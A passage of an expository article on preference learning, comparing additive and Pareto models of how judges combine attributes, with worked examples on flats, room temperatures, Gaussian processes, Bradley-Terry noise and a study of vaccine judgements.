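# Adding several utility functions into one or keeping them separate, and what this means for learning human values

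## Judges, attributes and the two ways of combining them

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that infers what a person values from their comparisons and choices. Online shops use it to recommend products, and developers of language models use it to train their systems on people's judgments of competing answers. The person who makes the comparisons or choices is called the judge.

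Judges often care about several things. Someone looking for a flat may want both quiet and light, but the quietest flat may be the darkest. A learner predicting this person's verdicts has to assume something about how the two concerns combine. It can assume that the person adds them into one overall score for each flat, or that they stay separate, so that one flat counts as better only when it is both quieter and lighter. These assumptions require different mathematics and can lead to different recommendations for the same person.

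### Preferences and utility functions

A preference relation records, for each pair of options, whether the judge thinks one better than the other. The notation a ≻ b means the judge strictly prefers a to b. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, require two properties of such a relation. Asymmetry means that a judge who prefers a to b does not also prefer b to a. Negative transitivity means that if a ≻ b, then for any third option c, either a ≻ c or c ≻ b (or both). Options placed on a scale satisfy this, because if a is above b, c must be below a or above b.

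Asymmetry and negative transitivity together imply ordinary transitivity. Suppose a ≻ b and b ≻ c. Since a ≻ b, negative transitivity implies that either a ≻ c or c ≻ b. Since b ≻ c, asymmetry rules out c ≻ b, so a ≻ c.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the judge finds at least one of them as good as the other. How demanding this is depends on which relation the definitions start from. The entry *Preferences* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from "at least as good as", and a judge is indifferent between two options when each is at least as good as the other. A judge may then find neither option at least as good as the other, which leaves a gap in the preference. More information or reflection closes some gaps, but others may remain, as when a person cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids in Giza would be worse than the extinction of the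 giant panda.

Benavoli and Azzimonti start from strict preference instead, and define indifference as the absence of a strict preference in either direction. Completeness then follows from asymmetry, but the definition treats a judge who is torn between two options as indifferent, the same as one who values them equally. The incompleteness now appears as a failure of negative transitivity.

A utility function u assigns a number to each option, and it represents the preference ≻ if a ≻ b holds exactly when u(a) > u(b). On a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preference is asymmetric and negatively transitive. Under those two properties, the options fall into tiers, with every option in a higher tier better than every option in a lower one, and numbering the tiers from lowest to highest gives a utility function. Infinite sets need further conditions.

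The numbers are not unique, since any increasing transformation of u represents the same preference. For example, utilities of 6, 5 and 4 give the same ranking as 100, 5 and −2. At this stage, only the order of the numbers has meaning, not the size of the differences between them.

### The sum and the Pareto comparison

Now let the judge care about d attributes, with an attribute utility u_i that scores options on the i-th of them. Benavoli and Azzimonti set two rules side by side. The first is additive scalarisation:

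u(a) = u_1(a) + ... + u_d(a)

The terms may also have weights. Once the judge has added the terms, the learner can treat the total u as a single unknown function and ignore its parts. This is the single-utility model, in which one function explains all the judge's comparisons apart from noise.

The second rule is the Pareto comparison:

a ≻ b if and only if u_i(a) > u_i(b) for every attribute i

If a is better on some attribute and b is better on another, the two are incomparable.

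Three flats show how far apart the rules are.

| Flat | u_1 (quiet) | u_2 (light) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| y | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The sum ranks them y, x, z. By Pareto comparison, y beats z because it is both quieter and lighter. But x is quieter and darker than both y and z, so it is incomparable to each. Negative transitivity fails because y ≻ z, yet neither y ≻ x nor x ≻ z. Incomparability is not transitive either, because y is incomparable to x and x to z, but y and z are comparable. No single utility function can represent this pattern, because it would have to give x the same number as both y and z while giving y a higher number than z.

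The Pareto set, meaning the options that no other option beats on every attribute, is {x, y}. The sum picks out y alone, which helps anyone who has to take one flat, but this choice depends on the units. If we multiply u_1 by a weight w and leave u_2 unchanged, flat x ranks above y when w exceeds 2 and below z when w is less than one half. Of the three pairwise rankings, only y above z holds for every positive weight. The Pareto comparison also stays the same if each attribute utility undergoes its own increasing transformation, whereas the sum needs a common scale on which one unit of quiet is worth a definite amount of light.

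Such a scale can be hard to justify. Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2012), in *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams*, a paper on planning under uncertainty, observe that a decision maker may be unable to put different consequences on one scale without making essentially arbitrary decisions. They also acknowledge that without a single scale, the set of unbeaten options can become huge. Whether a given judge's utilities add is partly an empirical question, and the judgements about vaccines discussed later test it.

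Marinescu and colleagues also use a weaker Pareto rule that allows ties, under which a beats b if a is at least as good on every attribute and strictly better on at least one. A fourth flat scoring (4,2) would beat x = (4,1) under this rule. It would not beat x under the strict rule because the two flats are equally quiet, even though the attributes do not conflict. The choice between the rules matters mostly where exact ties are common, such as when attributes are yes-or-no features.

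Adding also makes the attribute utilities unidentifiable if the learner sees only comparisons that the judge made with the sum, meaning that even unlimited data of that kind would not determine them. For example, flats scored (5,0), (6,0) and (4,0) have the same totals as x, y and z, so they would produce the same comparisons. A learner who needs to know how much this person cares about light needs some other source of information.

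### What the judge is able to answer

The data depend on the question as well as the judge. A forced comparison shows two options and accepts only "the first" or "the second". Someone who finds x and y incomparable still has to pick one, and the record looks the same as a real preference. Other questionnaires add a third answer for a tie. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable.

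The fourth answer is unusual in practice. Drago and colleagues note that researchers who train systems on human comparisons commonly attribute a missing preference to the judge's irrationality and discard the pair. Drago and colleagues instead agree with the economist Robert Aumann, who objected in 1962 that forcing a decision on someone who cannot choose is what violates the person's rationality. Reports of incomparability can also come from an ambiguous question or missing information, so a learner that interprets every such report as a conflict between attributes will sometimes be wrong.

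A learner may also see which options the judge keeps from a larger set. A choice function C maps each set A that the judge faces to C(A), the part of A that the judge keeps. If the judge keeps both x and y from {x, y, z}, the traditional reading is that the judge is indifferent between x and y. A more general reading is that nothing in the set beats either of them.

In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) collected data of this kind in a laboratory. The analysis covered 138 people, each of whom saw 50 menus of gift-card pairs and could keep as many items as they liked. On menus of two, they kept both items about 16 per cent of the time. For 100 of the 138, the choices were consistent with maximising a utility function after at most 15 of the 50 were set aside, and 83 of those 100 people were indifferent between at least two different items. One menu, drawn at random,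 determined the reward, and anyone who had kept everything on it received a random item from it. That should deter people from keeping everything if they care which item they get. However, inferring indifference from these choices assumes that the judge maximises one utility function. A person torn between two items might also be willing to leave the choice to chance.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that observed choices may be able to separate the two states, and the flats show how this could work. Suppose the judge keeps x and y from {x, y, z} and rejects z. If the judge were indifferent between x and y, with y better than z, then x would be better than z as well, and the judge would keep only x from the pair {x, z}. A judge who uses the Pareto comparison keeps both. So the smaller menu tells the learner something that the larger one did not. (Which choice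 functions fit separate utilities in general is a question for the case of the cupcakes.)

Even then, the whole pattern of x, y and z could come from a judge with a single utility who misses small differences, rather than from several attributes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anyone can tell the first from the last. Similarly, if y, x and z have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and the judge notices only gaps above 1.5, the judge prefers y to z and has no preference in the other two pairs. Larger differences can help to tell the explanations apart. If x kept getting quieter while staying just as dark, a judge who adds but misses small differences should eventually prefer it to y, while a Pareto judge never would.

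### Noise in the answers

People also make mistakes and change their minds, so most learning methods predict the probability of an answer instead of the answer itself. Two formulas dominate. The probit model is

P(a ≻ b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and σ > 0 sets how error-prone the judge is. The Bradley-Terry model is

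P(a ≻ b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

Both models can arise from a judge who adds random noise to each utility and then picks the option with the higher total. Normally distributed noise gives the probit form (with a constant absorbed into σ), and Gumbel noise, which follows a skewed bell curve, gives Bradley-Terry. The two curves are similar. With the sums from the table, Bradley-Terry gives y a 73 per cent chance of being picked over x, where the gap is 1, and an 88 per cent chance of being picked over z, where the gap is 2.

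Differences in utility now have a meaning, because they determine how often the judge gives each answer. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model determines utilities only up to an added constant, so raising every utility by 10 changes no probability. It also covers extensions that allow ties.

The Pareto comparison also has a noisy version. Benavoli and Azzimonti apply the probit formula to each attribute and multiply the results to get the probability that a beats b on every attribute. The probability of the answer "conflict" is one minus the probabilities that a beats b and that b beats a on every attribute. With σ = 1, it is about 83 per cent for x and y, and about 27 per cent for y and z.

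All formulas based on one utility obey a restriction that Fang and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity. If a beats b at least half the time, and b beats c at least half the time, then a must beat c at least as often as the higher of those two rates. A Pareto judge who faces forced comparisons and tosses a coin whenever two flats are incomparable violates this restriction. The judge picks y over z every time and z over x half the time, so y should beat x every time, but it does so only half the time. No formula based on one utility can reproduce these rates, however much data the learner collects.

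The fitting procedure still produces utilities. If the judge compares each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model ranks the flats y, x, z, with y beating x about 68 per cent of the time and beating z about 82 per cent. The sum gives the same order, but this judge never added anything and has no view on two of the three pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) raises the general problem that a fitted model may not recover the preferences behind the data when its assumption about their structure fails.

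This means that anyone trying to infer human values has to choose a model of the judge before reading the data. A learner who assumes a single utility function will infer one even where the judge was torn.

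## Learning one utility from comparisons of room temperatures

Alice exercises, works and rests at home, and someone wants to predict which room temperatures she prefers. She is the running example in Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial, where her utility for temperature has three peaks, one for each activity. A curve like this could arise if she has an attribute utility for each activity and silently adds them:

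u(t) = u_exercise(t) + u_work(t) + u_rest(t)

If she does, the single-utility model applies, and the learner only has to fit the total u.

### Each answer is an inequality

Benavoli and Azzimonti take the 16 whole-number temperatures from 10 to 25 °C and simulate Alice's answers for 19 pairs. Her utility u on this set is a list of 16 unknown numbers, and each answer is a linear inequality between two of them. For example, she prefers 19 °C to 21 °C, so u(19) − u(21) > 0. The answers fit into a matrix W with 19 rows and 16 columns. Each row has a 1 in the column of the temperature she preferred, a −1 in the column of the one she rejected, and zeros elsewhere. The 19 inequalities can then be written together as Wu > 0, which means that every entry of Wu is positive.

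The 16 temperatures form 120 pairs. Alice's answers settle 19 of these directly, and transitivity settles six more. For instance, she prefers 20 to 14 and 14 to 13, so she must prefer 20 to 13. These inequalities don't determine her preference in the other 95 pairs, which include every pair with 17 or 18, since neither temperature appears in her questions. To predict her answers for those 95 pairs, the learner needs another assumption, and a natural one is that similar temperatures have similar utilities.

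### A probability distribution over functions

A Gaussian process is a way to state that assumption precisely. It is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values of the function at any finite list of points have a joint normal distribution. A mean function (usually zero) and a kernel k specify the process, where k(s, t) is the covariance between u(s) and u(t). Benavoli and Azzimonti use the squared-exponential kernel:

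k(s, t) = exp(−(s − t)² / (2ℓ²))

The lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between the utilities of two temperatures falls as the temperatures move apart. In the example ℓ is 1.5, so the correlation is 0.80 for temperatures one degree apart, 0.41 for two degrees and less than 0.01 for five. The kernel can also have a variance that scales the whole function up or down. Error-free comparisons show only the order of the utilities, so Benavoli and Azzimonti fix the variance at one.

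This distribution is the prior, which describes the learner's beliefs before Alice answers anything. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of her answers under each possible u. If she makes no mistakes, that probability is one when Wu > 0 and zero otherwise. The posterior is therefore a truncated Gaussian, which is the original normal distribution with every function that contradicts an answer removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to total one.

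The kernel lets the learner use one answer to predict Alice's preferences between nearby temperatures. If she prefers 19 degrees to 21 degrees, the probability that she prefers 18 to 22 rises from 50 to about 84 per cent, because utility functions that fall from 19 to 21 usually also fall from 18 to 22. The probability that she prefers 10 to 12 stays at 50 per cent, because those temperatures are too far from 19 and 21.

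With many answers, no simple formula gives the averages of the truncated distribution, so Benavoli and Azzimonti approximate them by drawing random samples. The sampler starts from a function s that satisfies all the inequalities and draws a second function v from the prior. The combinations cos(φ)s + sin(φ)v form an ellipse. The sampler calculates which part of the ellipse satisfies the inequalities and picks a random point from that part as the next sample, so no samples have to be discarded.

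After 60,000 samples based on the 19 answers, the posterior for u(20) − u(18) still has substantial probability on both sides of zero, so it is unclear whether Alice prefers 20 or 18 degrees. After 40 answers, the probability that she prefers 20 is close to one. She does prefer 20, although she has still never compared the two.

Without the smoothness assumption, forty answers would not be enough to guarantee a complete ranking. There are about 21 trillion ways to rank 16 temperatures, and a yes-or-no question can at best halve the remaining rankings, so any method needs at least 45 questions for some rankings. Part of the learner's confidence therefore comes from the smoothness assumption in the kernel. If Alice especially liked exactly 18 degrees, the same method could be confident in a wrong ranking.

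### Answers that contain mistakes

The truncated Gaussian rules out any function that contradicts even one of Alice's answers, so if her answers form a cycle, it rules out every function. Benavoli and Azzimonti handle this by using the probit model, in which Alice is more likely to make a mistake when two temperatures have similar utilities.

If Alice prefers a to b in a single comparison, the posterior density of the difference Δ = u(a) − u(b) is proportional to the prior's bell curve multiplied by Φ(Δ/σ). Negative values of Δ remain possible, but they become less likely the further they are below zero. The result is a lopsided bell curve called a skew normal distribution. With many comparisons, the posterior over the whole function is a skew Gaussian process, meaning that the function's values at any finite list of points have a joint distribution of this kind. As σ shrinks to zero, Φ(Δ/σ)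 becomes a sharp cutoff at Δ = 0, and the posterior becomes a truncated Gaussian again.

The learner can sample from this process by adding an ordinary normal draw to a linear transformation of a truncated normal draw, so the sampler described above still works. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that replacing the posterior with a symmetric bell curve, a common shortcut, is less accurate because the true posterior is skewed.

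In the simulation with σ = 0.05, two of the 19 answers are wrong: Alice now says she prefers 15 to 19 and 21 to 19. These mistakes do not create a cycle, so a learner that assumed error-free answers would have accepted both as true. The probit model allows that they may be wrong. As before, the learner is undecided between 20 and 18 after 19 answers and nearly certain of 20 after 40.

The probit model assumes that mistakes in different answers are independent. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulate a case where draughts in the house change how much Alice likes particular temperatures, so the same disturbance affects every comparison involving that temperature. With 80 comparisons, the ordinary probit model fitted the disturbances as if they were part of her utility, and its uncertainty estimates were too low. A model with a shared error for each temperature did better.

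### What the single-utility assumption makes possible

A utility function ranks every option, including those the judge has never seen. The learner can use one fitted curve to predict how Alice would compare any two temperatures in the range, including 18.5 degrees. The learner also has to fit only one function, whereas keeping the attributes separate would require one Gaussian process per attribute. Exact computation with a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations, though standard approximations reduce this a great deal.

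Fitting is easier still when the utility is linear in measured features. Suppose each option a has known scores φ_1(a), ..., φ_d(a), and the judge's utility is

u(a) = w_1 φ_1(a) + ... + w_d φ_d(a)

with unknown weights w. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the learner chooses the weights that minimise

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−w · (φ(a) − φ(b))))

where the sum runs over the comparisons and a is the option that the judge preferred to b in each. The function log(1 + exp(−z)) curves upwards everywhere, since its second derivative is p(1 − p) with p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Because z is linear in w, each term is convex in w, and so is the sum. An algorithm that moves downhill therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one. (Losses with several utilities can lack this property, as the reinforcement learning case will show.)

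There are also results on how much data such a learner needs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the weights ŵ fitted to n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the utility differences over the pairs the judge compared. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. The constant C grows with the largest utility gap the model allows.

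A small error on those pairs does not guarantee good choices. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four options in which a learner who always picks the option with the highest fitted utility loses at least 0.1 units of utility on average, however many comparisons the judge makes. An option that appears in few comparisons can receive a high fitted utility by chance, and this learner tends to choose such overestimated options. They show that in the same example, a cautious learner, who lowers the estimates of options that the data cover poorly, has a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

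Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, distinguish predicting the judge's preferences from recovering the weights. If the answers contain no errors, a learner can predict all but a fraction ε of new comparisons from on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples. If the answers are noisy, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially in 1/ε in the worst case, where every pair is so close that the answers are almost random. When the pairs are sufficiently spread out, the number grows only polynomially under both Bradley-Terry and probit noise.

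Ge and colleagues prove that recovering the weights can be impossible even without noise. Their proof uses pairs in which one option is better on every feature. Any judge with positive weights prefers that option, so the answer can't be used to work out the weights.

The flats from the previous section show the same thing, if the learner knows their scores for quiet and light. Flat y beats z under any positive weights, but the rankings of x against y and of x against z depend on the weights. So an additive learner with error-free answers learns the weights from exactly the pairs that a Pareto judge would find incomparable. If such a judge has to choose between them anyway, the learner will infer a rate of exchange between quiet and light that the judge does not have.

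Bradley-Terry noise can make the weights easier to learn. Suppose the weights are w for quiet and 1 − w for light, and the judge compares z = (2,2) with a flat scoring (4,3). The second flat is better on both attributes, so a judge who made no errors would choose it whatever the value of w. With Bradley-Terry noise, the judge sometimes picks z by mistake, and how often depends on the difference in utility, which is 1 + w. We can therefore estimate w from the frequency of mistakes, but only if the noise formula is right.

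Choosing the questions helps more reliably. With two features and error-free answers, the learner can pick each pair so that the answer halves the range of possible values of w, and ten answers narrow it to less than a thousandth of its original width. For d features, Ge and colleagues give a method that finds the weights to within a distance ε using on the order of d log(√d/ε) questions. With noisy answers, their method asks each question many times and takes the majority answer, but a person who remembers their last answer may repeat a mistake, which would undermine this approach.

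*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* identifies two quantities that affect how much data a Bradley-Terry learner needs. The margin is the size of the utility differences, and smaller differences are harder to learn correctly. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons link the options. Alice's 19 answers link twelve temperatures into one group and 11 and 16 into another, while 17 and 18 are not linked to any other temperature. A learner that estimated each temperature's utility independently could not compare temperatures across these groups. The kernel makes these comparisons possible by assuming that the utility is smooth.

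All these guarantees assume that a single utility exists. If no utility function fits the judge's answer rates, more data brings the learner to the closest Bradley-Terry model instead of to the true rates. The closest model is the one with the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the true rates over the pairs in the data, so it can depend on which pairs the learner asked about. In a simulation in the same paper with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the data broke the Bradley-Terry assumption and 2.8 when they satisfied it.

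### Why the learner cannot recover the parts

Suppose the learner does want to know how Alice feels about temperature when she exercises, works and rests. It might seem that modelling the three utilities separately would help. Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022), in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, build their models on the fact that a sum of Gaussian processes is another Gaussian process. If the three processes are independent, the covariances between different ones are zero, so the covariance of the total is

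Cov(u(s), u(t)) = k_exercise(s, t) + k_work(s, t) + k_rest(s, t)

A learner who assumes three independent processes therefore makes the same predictions about overall comparisons as one who assumes a single process with the summed kernel, so the data can't be evidence for one assumption over the other.

Nor can they determine the parts, since, as with the flats, different attribute utilities can have the same total. Adding any function h of temperature to u_exercise and subtracting it from u_work does not affect the overall comparisons. The following two judges have the same overall utility:

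| Temperature | Judge 1: exercise, work, rest | Judge 2: exercise, work, rest | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 3, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 1 | 4 |
| 20 °C | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 6 |
| 23 °C | 0, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 3 | 5 |

Both judges prefer 20 degrees overall. If they stop exercising at home and add their other utilities as before, judge 1 prefers 23 degrees and judge 2 still prefers 20, each with a total of 5. No number of earlier overall comparisons could have revealed this difference to the learner. Asking "which temperature do you prefer for exercise?" would have revealed it.

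A Gaussian process will still produce an estimate for each part. *Feedback Linearization based on Gaussian Processes with event-triggered Online Learning* (2019), a paper on control systems, gives the formula for estimating one summand from noisy measurements of the sum. In Alice's case, the estimates depend on the kernels chosen for the three attribute utilities. If the kernels are equal, the learner attributes a third of the total to each activity, whatever Alice actually feels about exercise. Even if the learner knew the total exactly, two thirds of the prior variance of each attribute utility would remain. If the kernels differ, the learner might attribute slow changes in the curve to rest and rapid ones to exercise. This split is more informative only if the kernels correctly describe how smooth each attribute utility is.

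### When additivity makes a difference

The same reasoning shows that the sum itself is hardly an assumption when the attributes are hidden. Suppose Alice multiplies her three utilities instead of adding them, or follows some other increasing rule F. Then

u(t) = F(u_exercise(t), u_work(t), u_rest(t))

is again one number for each temperature, and the learner can fit it as before. In the other direction, any utility can be written as a sum of three parts, for example by dividing it by three. Comparisons of temperatures can therefore test whether Alice has a single utility, but they cannot test whether she got it by adding.

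This changes when the learner measures the attributes separately. Suppose Alice cares about temperature t and humidity h, and the learner observes both. If u(t, h) = u_1(t) + u_2(h), then

u(20, h) − u(18, h) = u_1(20) − u_1(18)

and humidity cancels out. If she prefers 20 degrees to 18 in dry air, she must also prefer it in damp air. That prediction could be wrong, so additivity is now a real assumption. (The next case tests it on people's judgements about vaccines.) It still does not single out addition completely. Multiplying positive attribute utilities gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms, so error-free comparisons cannot distinguish these two rules. But a judge who prefers 24 degrees to 20 only when the air is dry fits neither.

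When the assumption is right, learning takes less data. *Advanced Stationary and Non-Stationary Kernel Designs for Domain-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2021) illustrates this with a function of two inputs and data from only a small part of the input space. An additive kernel extends the patterns found along each axis to regions far from any observation. Alice's comparisons of temperatures at one humidity, and of humidities at one temperature, could then support predictions about every combination of the two.

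Separate measurement also makes the parts recoverable, except for a constant that can move from one function to the other without changing the sum. Lu and colleagues note this and prevent it by requiring each function to average zero over its own input. This requirement would not help with Alice's hidden activities, because all three utilities depend on the same temperature, so any h that averages zero could still move between them.

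The problem gets worse if the model also includes interactions, such as a term for temperature and humidity together, because an interaction term can include effects that come from a single input. In a simulation with two inputs, Lu and colleagues ran an unconstrained model nine times and got three different solutions. With their constraint, all nine runs agreed. On a standard dataset with eight inputs, they explained over 99 per cent of the variance with two single-input functions and one interaction between those two inputs. An earlier additive model had used an interaction among all eight inputs.

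Benavoli and Azzimonti took 679 real choices between plane, bus, car and train for journeys between Montreal and Toronto, and treated each choice as a preference for that mode over each of the others. The learner was given the cost, the time in the vehicle, the time outside it and the frequency of service. A utility that was a weighted sum of these attributes predicted 84 per cent of the held-out choices correctly, and a squared-exponential kernel over all four raised this to 90 per cent. Because the learner had these attributes, Benavoli and Azzimonti could also estimate how the train's appeal would change if it became faster and more expensive.

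The improvement from 84 to 90 per cent does not show that the travellers' utility is non-additive, because the flexible kernel drops two assumptions of the weighted sum at once. One is that the attributes' contributions add up, and the other is that every extra minute or dollar matters equally. A sum of four curved functions, one for each attribute, might have done as well as the kernel, but Benavoli and Azzimonti's comparison does not include one. The data also pool many travellers with the same household income, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between people.

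## Testing whether a judge adds, with judgements about vaccines

When the learner can measure the attributes, the judge's answers can show that the judge does not add. Decision theorists have worked out which answers are consistent with adding, and psychologists have compared people's actual judgements with those answers.

### Rankings that a sum can produce

A judge's preference has an additive representation if each attribute can be given a utility, u_1, ..., u_d, so that the judge prefers a to b exactly when a's utilities have the higher sum. This requires preferential independence, which means that if two options are equal on some attributes, the levels they share must not affect which option the judge prefers. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, give the example of a diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Adding a utility for the dish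 to a utility for the wine cannot represent this preference. Many decision analysts blame such failures on a poor choice of attributes, and a sum might work here if the match between wine and dish were a separate attribute.

With three or more attributes, independence must hold for groups of attributes as well as for single ones. Suppose someone scores flats by multiplying quiet by light and then adding size. More of each attribute is always better, so each is independent on its own. But the extra size needed to make up for a noisier flat depends on how light the flat is, so no sum gives the same ranking. If at least three attributes matter to the judge, independence for every group guarantees that some sum gives the judge's ranking, given two technical conditions. The levels of each attribute must be fine enough to match options exactly against each other, and no improvement may be infinitely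 more valuable than another.

Two attributes need a further condition. If we plot options by their two attribute utilities, the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the lines of equal total form three families of parallel lines. Debreu (2013), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, which first appeared in 1960, builds on a theorem about when three families of curves have this structure. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey gave an algebraic version, which uses a condition called double cancellation. Take any levels a, b, c of the first attribute and f, g, h of the second, and let ≽ mean "at least as good as":

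if (a, g) ≽ (b, f) and (b, h) ≽ (c, g), then (a, h) ≽ (c, f)

A judge who adds must satisfy this, because adding the first two inequalities and cancelling the terms for b and g gives the third.

Here are two judges' rankings of nine imaginary vaccines, with 9 for the best:

| Effectiveness | Judge A: low risk | Judge A: medium risk | Judge A: high risk | Judge B: low risk | Judge B: medium risk | Judge B: high risk |
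|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Medium | 8 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Low | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Both judges satisfy independence, since every row falls from left to right and every column falls from top to bottom. Judge A could be adding, with utilities of 8, 5 and 0 for effectiveness and 6, 2 and 0 for risk. Judge B's ranking, which comes from Bouyssou and Pirlot, differs from judge A's only in the order of two neighbouring vaccines, but adding utilities cannot produce it. Judge B prefers low effectiveness with medium risk to medium effectiveness with high risk (3 against 2), and medium effectiveness with low risk to high effectiveness with medium risk (8 against 7). Double cancellation then requires low effectiveness with low risk to be at least as good as high effectiveness with high risk, but judge B ranks it lower (4 against 6).

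A three-by-three table is a weak test, though, because only six of the 42 strict rankings that satisfy independence with the levels in this order violate double cancellation. Larger tables are stricter tests. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that no finite list of conditions is enough for tables of every size, but a computer can check any particular table by linear programming, since each preference is again a linear inequality.

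When the levels are fine enough, comparisons determine the attribute utilities up to a common unit and a separate zero for each. Suppose that a price rise from $20 to $120 exactly cancels out an improvement in effectiveness from 50 to 60 per cent, or one from 60 to 75 per cent. Then the two improvements are worth the same amount to this judge. If an analyst draws up each attribute's utility separately, the utilities are not guaranteed to add up correctly. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Smith, 2022) discusses a study in which project teams agreed on a shape for each attribute's function, and analysts then weighted and added the functions. Independence ensures that some set of functions adds up correctly, but the teams may have chosen different ones.

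### A test with lotteries

As the previous section noted, a product of positive utilities gives the same ranking as a sum of their logarithms. Lotteries can separate the two rules if the judge maximises expected utility. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's test offers two lotteries over options with two attributes:

- a fifty-fifty chance of best on both attributes or worst on both
- a fifty-fifty chance of best on the first and worst on the second, or worst on the first and best on the second

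Each attribute has an even chance of being at its best in both lotteries, so a judge who adds is indifferent between them. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, state the general result, which is that utility is additive exactly when the judge's preferences among lotteries depend only on the probabilities for each attribute taken separately. (Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums, which also uses lotteries, belongs to the later section on choosing an action.)

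If the test fails, a product may replace the sum. This requires mutual utility independence, meaning that the judge's preferences among lotteries over any group of attributes do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. Scale u and every u_i from 0 to 1, and let k_i be the utility of an option that is best on attribute i and worst on the rest. The utility is then either the sum of the k_i u_i, or

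1 + k u = (1 + k k_1 u_1)(1 + k k_2 u_2) ... (1 + k k_d u_d)

where k is a nonzero constant that makes u equal 1 when every u_i is 1. With two attributes this becomes

u = k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + (1 − k_1 − k_2) u_1 u_2

The first lottery has an expected utility of 1/2 and the second has (k_1 + k_2)/2. A judge with k_1 = k_2 = 0.3 prefers the first, because each attribute is worth more to this judge when the other is good. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* shows that analysts can check for this form by asking only about trade-offs between two attributes at a time and lotteries over a single attribute. It describes an application to a six-attribute problem about developing Mexico City's airport.

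If a judge multiplies attribute utilities, modelling the judge with a sum can reverse a decision, even when one plan has the higher expected utility on every attribute. In an example from Ha and Haddawy, plan 1 gives an even chance of attribute utilities (1,0) or (0,1). Plan 2 gives each of these with probability 1/4 and otherwise gives (1/3, 1/3). Expected utility on each attribute is 1/2 under plan 1 and 5/12 under plan 2. But if the judge's utility is the product, plan 1 has an expected utility of 0, because one factor is always zero, and plan 2 has 1/18. So under uncertainty, even a Pareto comparison of expected attribute utilities can favour the wrong plan. Ha and Haddawy prove that this comparison is safe if utility is additive, or if the attributes are statistically independent under both plans and each is utility independent of the rest.

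### The vaccine study

*Multiattribute judgment* (Birnbaum, 2021) tests whether an additive model describes people's intentions to accept a COVID-19 vaccine. In autumn 2020, before the United States had authorised any such vaccine, 104 undergraduates at California State University, Fullerton, read descriptions of hypothetical vaccines and rated how likely they would be to take each one, from "very very unlikely" to "very very likely". Birnbaum plots the answers on a scale from 1 to 11.

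The vaccines varied in price, risk and effectiveness. The price was $20, $400 or $10,000. The risk was one of four outcomes in trials: sore arms in 5 per cent of people, two weeks of fevers and headaches in 10 per cent, kidney damage in 5 per cent, or heart attacks in 1 per cent. Effectiveness had five levels, with between 10 and 50 per cent of vaccinated people still getting sick. Each student judged all 60 combinations, as well as every description that mentioned only one or two of the attributes, which made 119 judgements.

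The incomplete descriptions let Birnbaum compare two models. In the additive model, the rating is

w_0 s_0 + w_P p + w_R r + w_E e

where p, r and e are the values of the price, risk and effectiveness, the w's are weights, and s_0 is the judge's impression before learning anything. An attribute that the description leaves out has a weight of zero. The averaging model divides the same expression by the sum of the weights that are present. For complete descriptions this divisor is constant, so the two models make the same predictions. They differ when information is missing. Under addition, price should have the same effect whether it appears alone or with other facts, but under averaging, its effect should shrink as the other facts take up more of the weight.

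The effects did shrink for most students. Price had a greater effect alone than in complete descriptions for 88 of the 104 students, risk for 86 and effectiveness for 87. If the students had been adding, each effect should have been greater alone for only about half of them. The complete descriptions also matter because students given only some of the facts might have guessed the others, which could change the effects in other ways.

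There, both models predict that improving one attribute raises the rating by the same amount whatever the other attributes are. But improvements raised the rating less when another attribute was bad. Averaging the students' ratings cannot have created this pattern, because if each student's ratings were additive, their average would be too.

Birnbaum therefore used a third model, configural weighting, which starts from the weighted average and adds

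ω × (highest value − lowest value)

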